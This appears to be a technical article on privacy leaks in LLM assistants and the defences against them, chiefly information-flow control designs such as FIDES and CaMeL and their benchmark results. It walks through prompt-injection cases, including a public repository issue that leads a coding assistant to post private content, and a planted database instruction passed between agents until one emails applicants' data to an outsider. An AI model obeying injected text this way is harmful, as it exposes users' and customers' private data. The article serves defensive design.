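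*GPT-5 “Retry” Behavior and Cross-Session Context Contamination* (Aharon) describes tests by the security company Knostic. A tester sent ChatGPT a message over the length limit, got an error and clicked Retry. The new request didn't contain the message, and the answer was unrelated to it. This happened every time, on several accounts.

The fault is therefore repeatable, but the tests show only that the answers were unrelated. Knostic didn't confirm that any of them contained another user's data, and Aharon calls the proposed causes speculative. A simpler explanation is that the model received a payload with no question. A model will still write something in that case, and the result can look like part of a stranger's conversation. Planting a random string in a second account would have been a better test.

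*Cross-session content leakage* describes a Windows user of the coding tool Cursor who asked about a serial port and got Mac file paths and output from an unfamiliar project. Cursor's staff traced the request and found one user on one machine, with no other session mixed in. They concluded that the model, which Cursor had selected automatically, had made up the text, a known problem with that model.

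The trace is good evidence against a mix-up in Cursor's own systems, although it might not reveal one at an outside model provider. The staff also argued that a real leak would have led to real files, whereas the strange paths all led to "file not found" errors. This argument is weaker because the agent was looking on the user's own computer, where another person's files would be missing even if their paths had leaked.

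A similar report from July 2026, *Cross-tenant / cross-user session bleed*, is harder to assess. The user, canardleteer, was working on a Linux computer when the Cursor agent suddenly turned to a Chinese-language web project, with a specific Mac username and related file names. Cursor's staff called this a hallucination before they had the conversation's ID. The user then posted the sequence of tool calls, which included no web search and showed that the other project's paths first appeared in the model's own calls. That rules out search results as the source but is consistent with both invented text and a fault earlier in the service. Cursor opened a ticket but did not explain the cause in the thread. When the user asked the model, it called the details "oddly specific for pure invention", but this is weak evidence because a model has no access to how the service routed its request.

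In another user's report, the leaked text may be traceable to its source. *Agent Context Isolation Seems to Break During Skill Usage* describes a Cursor agent that was supposed to review code on GitHub but also posted a reply in an unrelated Slack thread belonging to another agent session. A model is very unlikely to guess the address of a real thread, so if the account is accurate, text passed between sessions, though not necessarily between customers.

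## Designs that keep private data from the model or the recipient

Ordinary code that checks who owns a record before releasing it can fix both the connection fault at ChatGPT and the shared answer cache. Ordinary code can also prevent many leaks that involve the model, and it works best close to the data's source. If the order system never returns the fraud score, the score can't appear in a payload, a tool argument, a log or a cached answer, whereas a filter on the final answer protects only that answer.

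Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, show how much the early steps can matter. They study a chain of N agents, each with some private data of its own, in which every agent passes its output to the next. If the output of agent i reveals at most εᵢ about that agent's data, measured as mutual information, the final output reveals at most

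Σ 2ᴺ⁻ⁱ εᵢ

about all the private data together. With three agents and a limit of 0.1 each, the bound is 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.7, and more than half of it comes from the first agent. This is an upper limit, and it assumes that the agents' private data are independent, so a real chain may leak much less.

### Narrower lookups under the user's own rights

The shop can limit which orders its lookup can read and which fields it returns. When a customer signs in, the application can pass the customer's identity to the order system, which releases only that customer's orders. The identity comes from the login session, so nothing the model writes can alter it. A customer who types a neighbor's order number gets an error. Filtering long-term memory by owner works the same way if the filter runs before the search.

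The shop also needs a separate lookup for the assistant, because its staff still need all twelve fields on their own screens. The programmer should list the fields to return, not the fields to remove. That way, if the shop later adds a credit limit to its order records, the new field stays out of the payload until someone decides to include it.

Running a tool with the user's access rights doesn't stop leaks to third parties. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes an attack in which a stranger files a report in a company's public code repository, asking for information from a private one. A coding assistant working for an employee reads the report, fetches the private content and posts it as a public comment. Every lookup passes its access check because the employee may read both repositories. The assistant goes wrong only at the last step, when it posts private content on a public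 page. The email that disclosed a user's blood pressure drug to an employer also went wrong when the information was sent, because the user had every right to the stored entry.

### References, clearing and expiry

Tools often need passwords or access keys that the model doesn't need to see. The application can keep them in its own storage and attach the right one after the model has written a tool call. This would have stopped the agents that read a stranger's mail with a login from shared memory, because the application would have attached only the current user's login.

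Other values can also stay outside the payload. The application can store the tracking number and give the model a reference such as "tracking_1". The model puts the reference into its call to the courier's service, and the application swaps in the real number just before sending. It can fill in the delivery address on the customer's screen the same way. However, the model can't reason about a value it doesn't receive, so it can't detect a missing house number, for example. And if the model writes "address_1" into a message to the supplier, the application will insert the real address unless its code checks which tools may receive it.

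When the model has to read private data, the application can limit how long that data stays in the context. Once the assistant has answered the question about the parcel, the application can replace the order record in the history with a note that a lookup took place. If the customer asks about the order again, the model can repeat the lookup. Clearing the record doesn't remove details that the model has already repeated in an answer or that the application has copied into a summary or long-term memory.

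RAND's *Memory Management, Delete When Able, Encrypt or Purge Stored Prompts and Results* recommends disabling, encrypting or purging memory that the application no longer needs, so that later sessions can't retrieve private data or old tool outputs. Purging is the strongest of these protections. Encryption protects the data if someone steals the database, but it keeps an entry from the model only while the application withholds the key.

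Someone also has to decide when the application no longer needs an entry. Lin and colleagues warn that sensitive content builds up indefinitely unless it expires automatically or users can delete it. *memorywire* (Munirathinam, 2026) proposes a common format for memory software in which each entry can have an expiry date. A separate command removes entries by age or by the number of days since they were last retrieved. The second condition is weak for privacy because an entry that keeps turning up in unrelated tasks never qualifies for removal.

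A command to forget may also leave more behind than users expect. By default, memorywire performs a soft deletion that preserves an audit trail, and the developer has to request a hard deletion to meet a legal demand for erasure. Munirathinam also found that Cognee, a memory product, doesn't reveal its records' internal identifiers through its public interface for adding data, so outside software can't delete individual records. Developers should check how deletion works before promising users that they can remove a fact.

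### Checks on what leaves

The application can inspect answers, tool arguments and log entries before they go out. The simplest check searches for private values the application already knows, such as the supplier's price. It catches exact copies but misses reworded information, such as a reply that calls the customer a high fraud risk.

The shop can check tool arguments more strictly because it knows what the courier needs. It can accept only a tracking number in the correct format and remove the optional notes argument from the tool definition. It can also log that a lookup took place without logging the result. That makes faults harder to investigate, so the shop might keep complete records for a few days with tighter access controls.

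Many defenses let the model decide what to disclose. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) tested an elaborate prompt that told an agent to verify identities and obtain consent before sharing anything. The agent leaked 1.9% to 3.0% of private items under the attacks the prompt's developers had prepared it for, and 43.8% to 75.6% under three new ones. The new attacks made disclosure look like ordinary work, so the model didn't recognize that the consent rule applied. In one of them, the agent revealed which records were genuine by choosing which to delete, a leak that a filter scanning outgoing text for secrets would miss.

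The researchers' own defense, FlowSeal, labels each private record with its owner, based on where the record came from. Code outside the model then intercepts every tool call that writes or shares something, whether or not the model has flagged a privacy risk. When a call might reveal a protected record, a second model compares the call with the record without seeing the conversation, so an attacker can't use the conversation to influence the result. Leak rates fell to between 0% and 3.3%. The agent completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% under the best of the other defenses. The code guarantees that the comparison takes place, but the second model can still get it wrong.

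### The shop's order record after the changes

With these changes, the question about the late parcel puts three of the twelve fields into the payload:

| Fields | Where they are now |
|---|---|
| Order number, order status, delivery date | In the payload |
| Tracking number, delivery address | In the application's storage, with references in the payload |
| Items, amount paid, payment method | In the order system until the customer asks about them |
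| Supplier's name, supplier's price, fraud score, staff note | In the order system, where the assistant can't read them |

As long as the new lookup works correctly, the assistant can't tell the customer the fraud score, send the staff note to the courier or copy the supplier's price into a log, because it never receives them. Clever wording and planted instructions don't change this. The customer also can't get a neighbor's order.

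Other leaks are less likely but still possible. The lookup no longer adds the delivery address to the payload, but an address the customer types into the chat still ends up there. An old complaint may still come back from long-term memory. The customer may also guess the reason for a delay if the order status reads "held for review", so the shop should check what its status messages reveal.

These changes don't prevent a gateway from swapping two customers' answers or a user from extracting the system prompt. The model provider receives fewer fields but still receives the conversation.

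The model also can no longer read the staff note explaining why the order left the warehouse late, so it might invent a reason if the customer asks. The shop could add a thirteenth field for employees to write an explanation to the customer, and tell the assistant to refer the question to staff when that field is empty.

### How information-flow control works

Removing fields works when the shop knows the assistant will never need them. This is harder with an assistant for the shop's employees, which may need the fraud score to review an order and may write to the customer a minute later. Information-flow control, a technique from the 1970s, lets a program receive private data but restricts where that data can go afterwards. Microsoft explains it in three steps.

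Each piece of data gets a **confidentiality label**, such as a list of the people who may read it. In Microsoft's example, Alex asks an agent to answer some emails. One is from Priya and previews the quarterly sales, so it is labeled {Alex, Priya}. Another is from Marco, who is curious about the sales but may not see them yet, and it is labeled {Alex, Marco}.

**Carry the labels along.** When the agent produces something from two sources, x and y, only people who may read both may read the result, z:

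readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y).

After the agent has read both emails, anything it writes has the label {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}.

**Check before acting.** Before a tool sends z, code outside the model tests whether

recipients ⊆ readers(z).

The label {Alex} does not include Marco, so the code blocks the reply or asks Alex to approve it. If Priya had copied Marco on her email, the label would be {Alex, Marco} and the reply could go out.

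No attacker is involved in this example. The check would also catch a paraphrase, because the label depends on what the model read, not on its wording. But the check would also block a reply to Marco that only confirmed a lunch date, since the agent had already read Priya's email.

A second label records integrity, meaning whether the data comes from a trusted source. Anything the model writes after reading untrusted text is also untrusted. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) combines the two labels in two rules. The first rule blocks prompt injection by letting an agent take a consequential action, such as making a payment, only if everything that influenced the decision is trusted. The second rule is the test on recipients, which limits what an injected instruction could send out.

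Some of these systems' policies allow a message if it passes *either* rule, on the assumption that a disclosure in a fully trusted context must be intentional. The shop's own order records are trusted, so under such a policy a model could send the fraud score to the customer by mistake. Costa and colleagues' standard design checks tool calls but not replies to the user, who in their setting is allowed to see the data. The shop would have to treat the chat window as another recipient and apply the second rule to every reply.

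### What FIDES guarantees and what it costs

Costa and colleagues built these rules into FIDES, an agent design from Microsoft. The main difficulty is that one untrusted email makes everything the model writes afterwards untrusted, which blocks most useful actions. FIDES therefore hides such data behind references, which it calls variables, but only when the data would make the conversation's label more restrictive. The model can still read everything else.

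If the agent needs to know something about the hidden text, it can query a second model that has no tools. For example, the agent may have to add a meeting to the calendar if an email requests one. The second model reads the email and can answer only yes or no, so an attacker has almost no way to pass an instruction to the main model. If the answer is yes, another query extracts the meeting details into a variable, which goes to the calendar tool without the main model reading its contents.

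The FIDES guarantee covers direct flows of labeled data through tool calls, but not what an observer can work out from the agent's behavior. If the shop's assistant transferred every customer with a high fraud score to a human, the transfer would reveal that the score was high. The guarantee also depends on tools and their descriptions being trustworthy, so it doesn't cover attacks like ContextLeak.

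The researchers tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks with planted attacks. An unprotected agent carried out 152 of the injected instructions. With the rules switched on, no attack broke them. The table shows the share of ordinary tasks completed when nobody was attacking:

| Tasks | No protection | Labels and rules only | FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
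| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

The average completion rate, weighted by the number of tasks in each group, fell from about 82% without protection to 52% with FIDES. It was 41% with labels and rules alone, so hiding the data recovered part of the loss. Some of the remaining loss is deliberate, because several banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the first rule forbids. Other failures occurred because the model had trouble with variables. A stronger model, OpenAI's o1, raised completion in the travel tasks from 41% to 68%.

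In these tests, the researchers hid data because it was untrusted, not because it was confidential, so the results tell us more about prompt injection than about privacy. The drawbacks of hiding confidential values from an agent that needs to work with them could be different.

### CaMeL and chains of agents

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, separates planning from reading more strictly. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. One model receives the user's request and the tool descriptions, and writes a complete program for the task before any tool runs. A second model, which has no tools, processes the untrusted data. The software that runs the program tracks where each value came from and can check a policy before each tool call. An attacker's text may determine which of the program's existing branches runs, but it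 can't add a step.

Papers differ on how much CaMeL reduces task performance. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that it stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo with comparable task performance. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports a loss of up to 30% for CaMeL, FIDES and similar designs. The FIDES results above are consistent with the larger loss.

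Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL with newer models in systems where a coordinating agent hands work to specialists. On industrial maintenance tasks, giving each agent its own CaMeL protection lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. For the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the rate fell by 13.4 points.

Protecting each agent separately also failed to stop some attacks. In one test, a database of job applicants contained a planted instruction. The database agent and the coordinator both treated it as data, but the coordinator then included it in a request to a third agent. That agent treated the request as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. The researchers' fix, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels. In a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks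 succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, 0.2% with separate protection and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The fix lowered performance on the maintenance tasks by another 3.2 points on average.

All these tests ran without any policy on where data may go. The results show that attackers couldn't change the agents' plans, but they leave open whether CaMeL would keep the fraud score from a customer when an ordinary plan includes messaging them.

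### Successors and first deployments

Kolluri and colleagues argue that the usual comparison is unfair to protected agents because benchmarks let unprotected agents act freely, while real products usually ask for the user's approval before each consequential step. When no approvals are available, an unprotected agent running on o3-mini completes 24.3% of the AgentDojo tasks and FIDES completes 50.1%. Their new agent, PRUDENTIA, completes 59.1% because it takes the rules into account when planning.

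PRUDENTIA can also ask the user to vouch for a source. If an email contains ten things to do, the user approves the email once instead of approving ten actions. The researchers deliberately left out a similar option for private data because whether it's appropriate to release a secret depends on the situation, so the user has to approve each message that would release private data.

Other designs relax parts of the scheme. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) lets the model that reads untrusted data call some tools, and uses labels to restrict what the model can do afterwards. *APPA* (2026) accepts tools with partial labels or none, so a developer can add labels gradually.

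Microsoft has begun to put information-flow control into products. *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced FIDES as an experimental feature of Agent Framework, the company's toolkit for building agents. GitHub's Copilot command-line assistant also has experimental support, and GitHub's MCP server can label content from private repositories as private. So far, the Copilot version enforces rules only for selected tools from that server.

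The deployment in Agent Framework also depends heavily on the developer. An unlabeled tool counts as trusted and public, so if the shop's programmer forgot to label the order lookup, the fraud score could be sent anywhere without a warning. The built-in confidentiality levels are public, private and user identity. They don't record *whose* data it is, so keeping customer A's address from customer B would require reader lists or separate sessions. Microsoft offers a gateway for MCP tools with reader lists, but the developer has to write a labeling function and write or choose a rule for each tool.

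### The case for deterministic boundaries

Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, argue that training can never replace checks of this kind. Instructions and outside documents reach the model in one sequence, so it can only tell them apart by their content, which an attacker can fake, including by imitating role markers. Even a perfectly aligned model can't verify where a sentence came from. A single successful attack may expose a password, so a low failure rate isn't enough, and code outside the model must make the final decision.

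In a proposed design called Trinity, the model can only suggest actions from a fixed list, and a program that contains no language model allows or denies each one according to labels. The part of the system that reads outside documents can't carry out privileged actions. By default, Trinity forbids writing one user's data to memory that others can read.

The argument convincingly explains why training gives no guarantee. However, its central theorem has only a short proof sketch, and it shows that a model can be fooled but not how often. Bhattarai and Vu also limit their claim to unauthorized actions and data flows. They don't promise to remove every private detail from free text, and an email that the rules allow can still do harm.

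They want the rules in such a system to wrongly block less than 5% of actions and lower task success by less than 10%. They haven't measured either, and task success fell by far more than 10% when FIDES was used with GPT-4o. The objection they take most seriously is that nobody can write rules that correctly judge every action. They reply that the program only has to enforce rules people have chosen, and that blocking some legitimate work is acceptable.

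Critics think strict boundaries have serious drawbacks. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) warns of label explosion, in which every piece of data ends up with every label, so the labels no longer distinguish anything. It also points out that a cautious rule will stop agents from following an outside document or releasing selected private information, even when they have good reason to.

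In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated how far labels spread when agents share tasks of up to 20 tool calls and keep every label they pick up. Giving the sensitive tools to a few dedicated agents reduced the spread. Using more agents also reduced it, but could make the number of links to monitor grow with the square of the number of agents. No arrangement stopped the spread. The simulation did not use a language model, and it measured the share of calls with a sensitive label, not failed tasks. It still supports their conclusion that a usable system needs a controlled way to remove labels.

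One design estimates which inputs influenced a tool call and keeps only their labels. In tests, *Sightline* (2026) removed clearly more unnecessary labels than six of seven alternatives, and no attack got past its integrity rule. It kept the necessary labels in almost all attack cases, but a system that drops even one necessary label loses its guarantee for the data that label covered.

People also have to assign the labels correctly. Suppose a staff note reads: "Prefers delivery to the side door. Possible refund fraud." The courier should get the first sentence but not the second. A single label for the whole note would either withhold the delivery instruction or release the suspicion, so an employee or a program has to split the note, and may do it badly.

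### Cheaper defenses without a guarantee

Instructions, training and output filters avoid most of these drawbacks. A deployer can add a rule to the system prompt in a minute, and a better-trained model improves every application that uses it. Tracking labels takes engineering work and can slow the agent down. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) reports substantial delays in designs that use variables or run the model several times.

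Simpler defenses can work very well against known attacks. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests without CaMeL, injected instructions succeeded 36.1% of the time with GPT-4.1 but in none of 949 attempts with GPT-5.5. CaMeL therefore could not have measurably improved GPT-5.5's security on this benchmark, but it would still have reduced the number of tasks completed. However, these tests used attacks that were fixed in advance. Kolluri and colleagues cite a study by Nasr and colleagues in which attackers who adapted their methods defeated a combination of two training-based defenses every time and got past 12 other defenses with similar ease.

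The choice therefore depends on what the assistant can reach. The shop's customer assistant now reads three fields of the customer's own order, so a good model with clear instructions is probably enough to handle the remaining risk. An employee's assistant that reads fraud notes, opens outside emails and writes to customers could leak much more, so a check on recipients is worthwhile even if it blocks some messages. The check can still fail if every blocked message becomes a request for approval. Kolluri and colleagues warn that people who see too many such requests start to approve them without reading.
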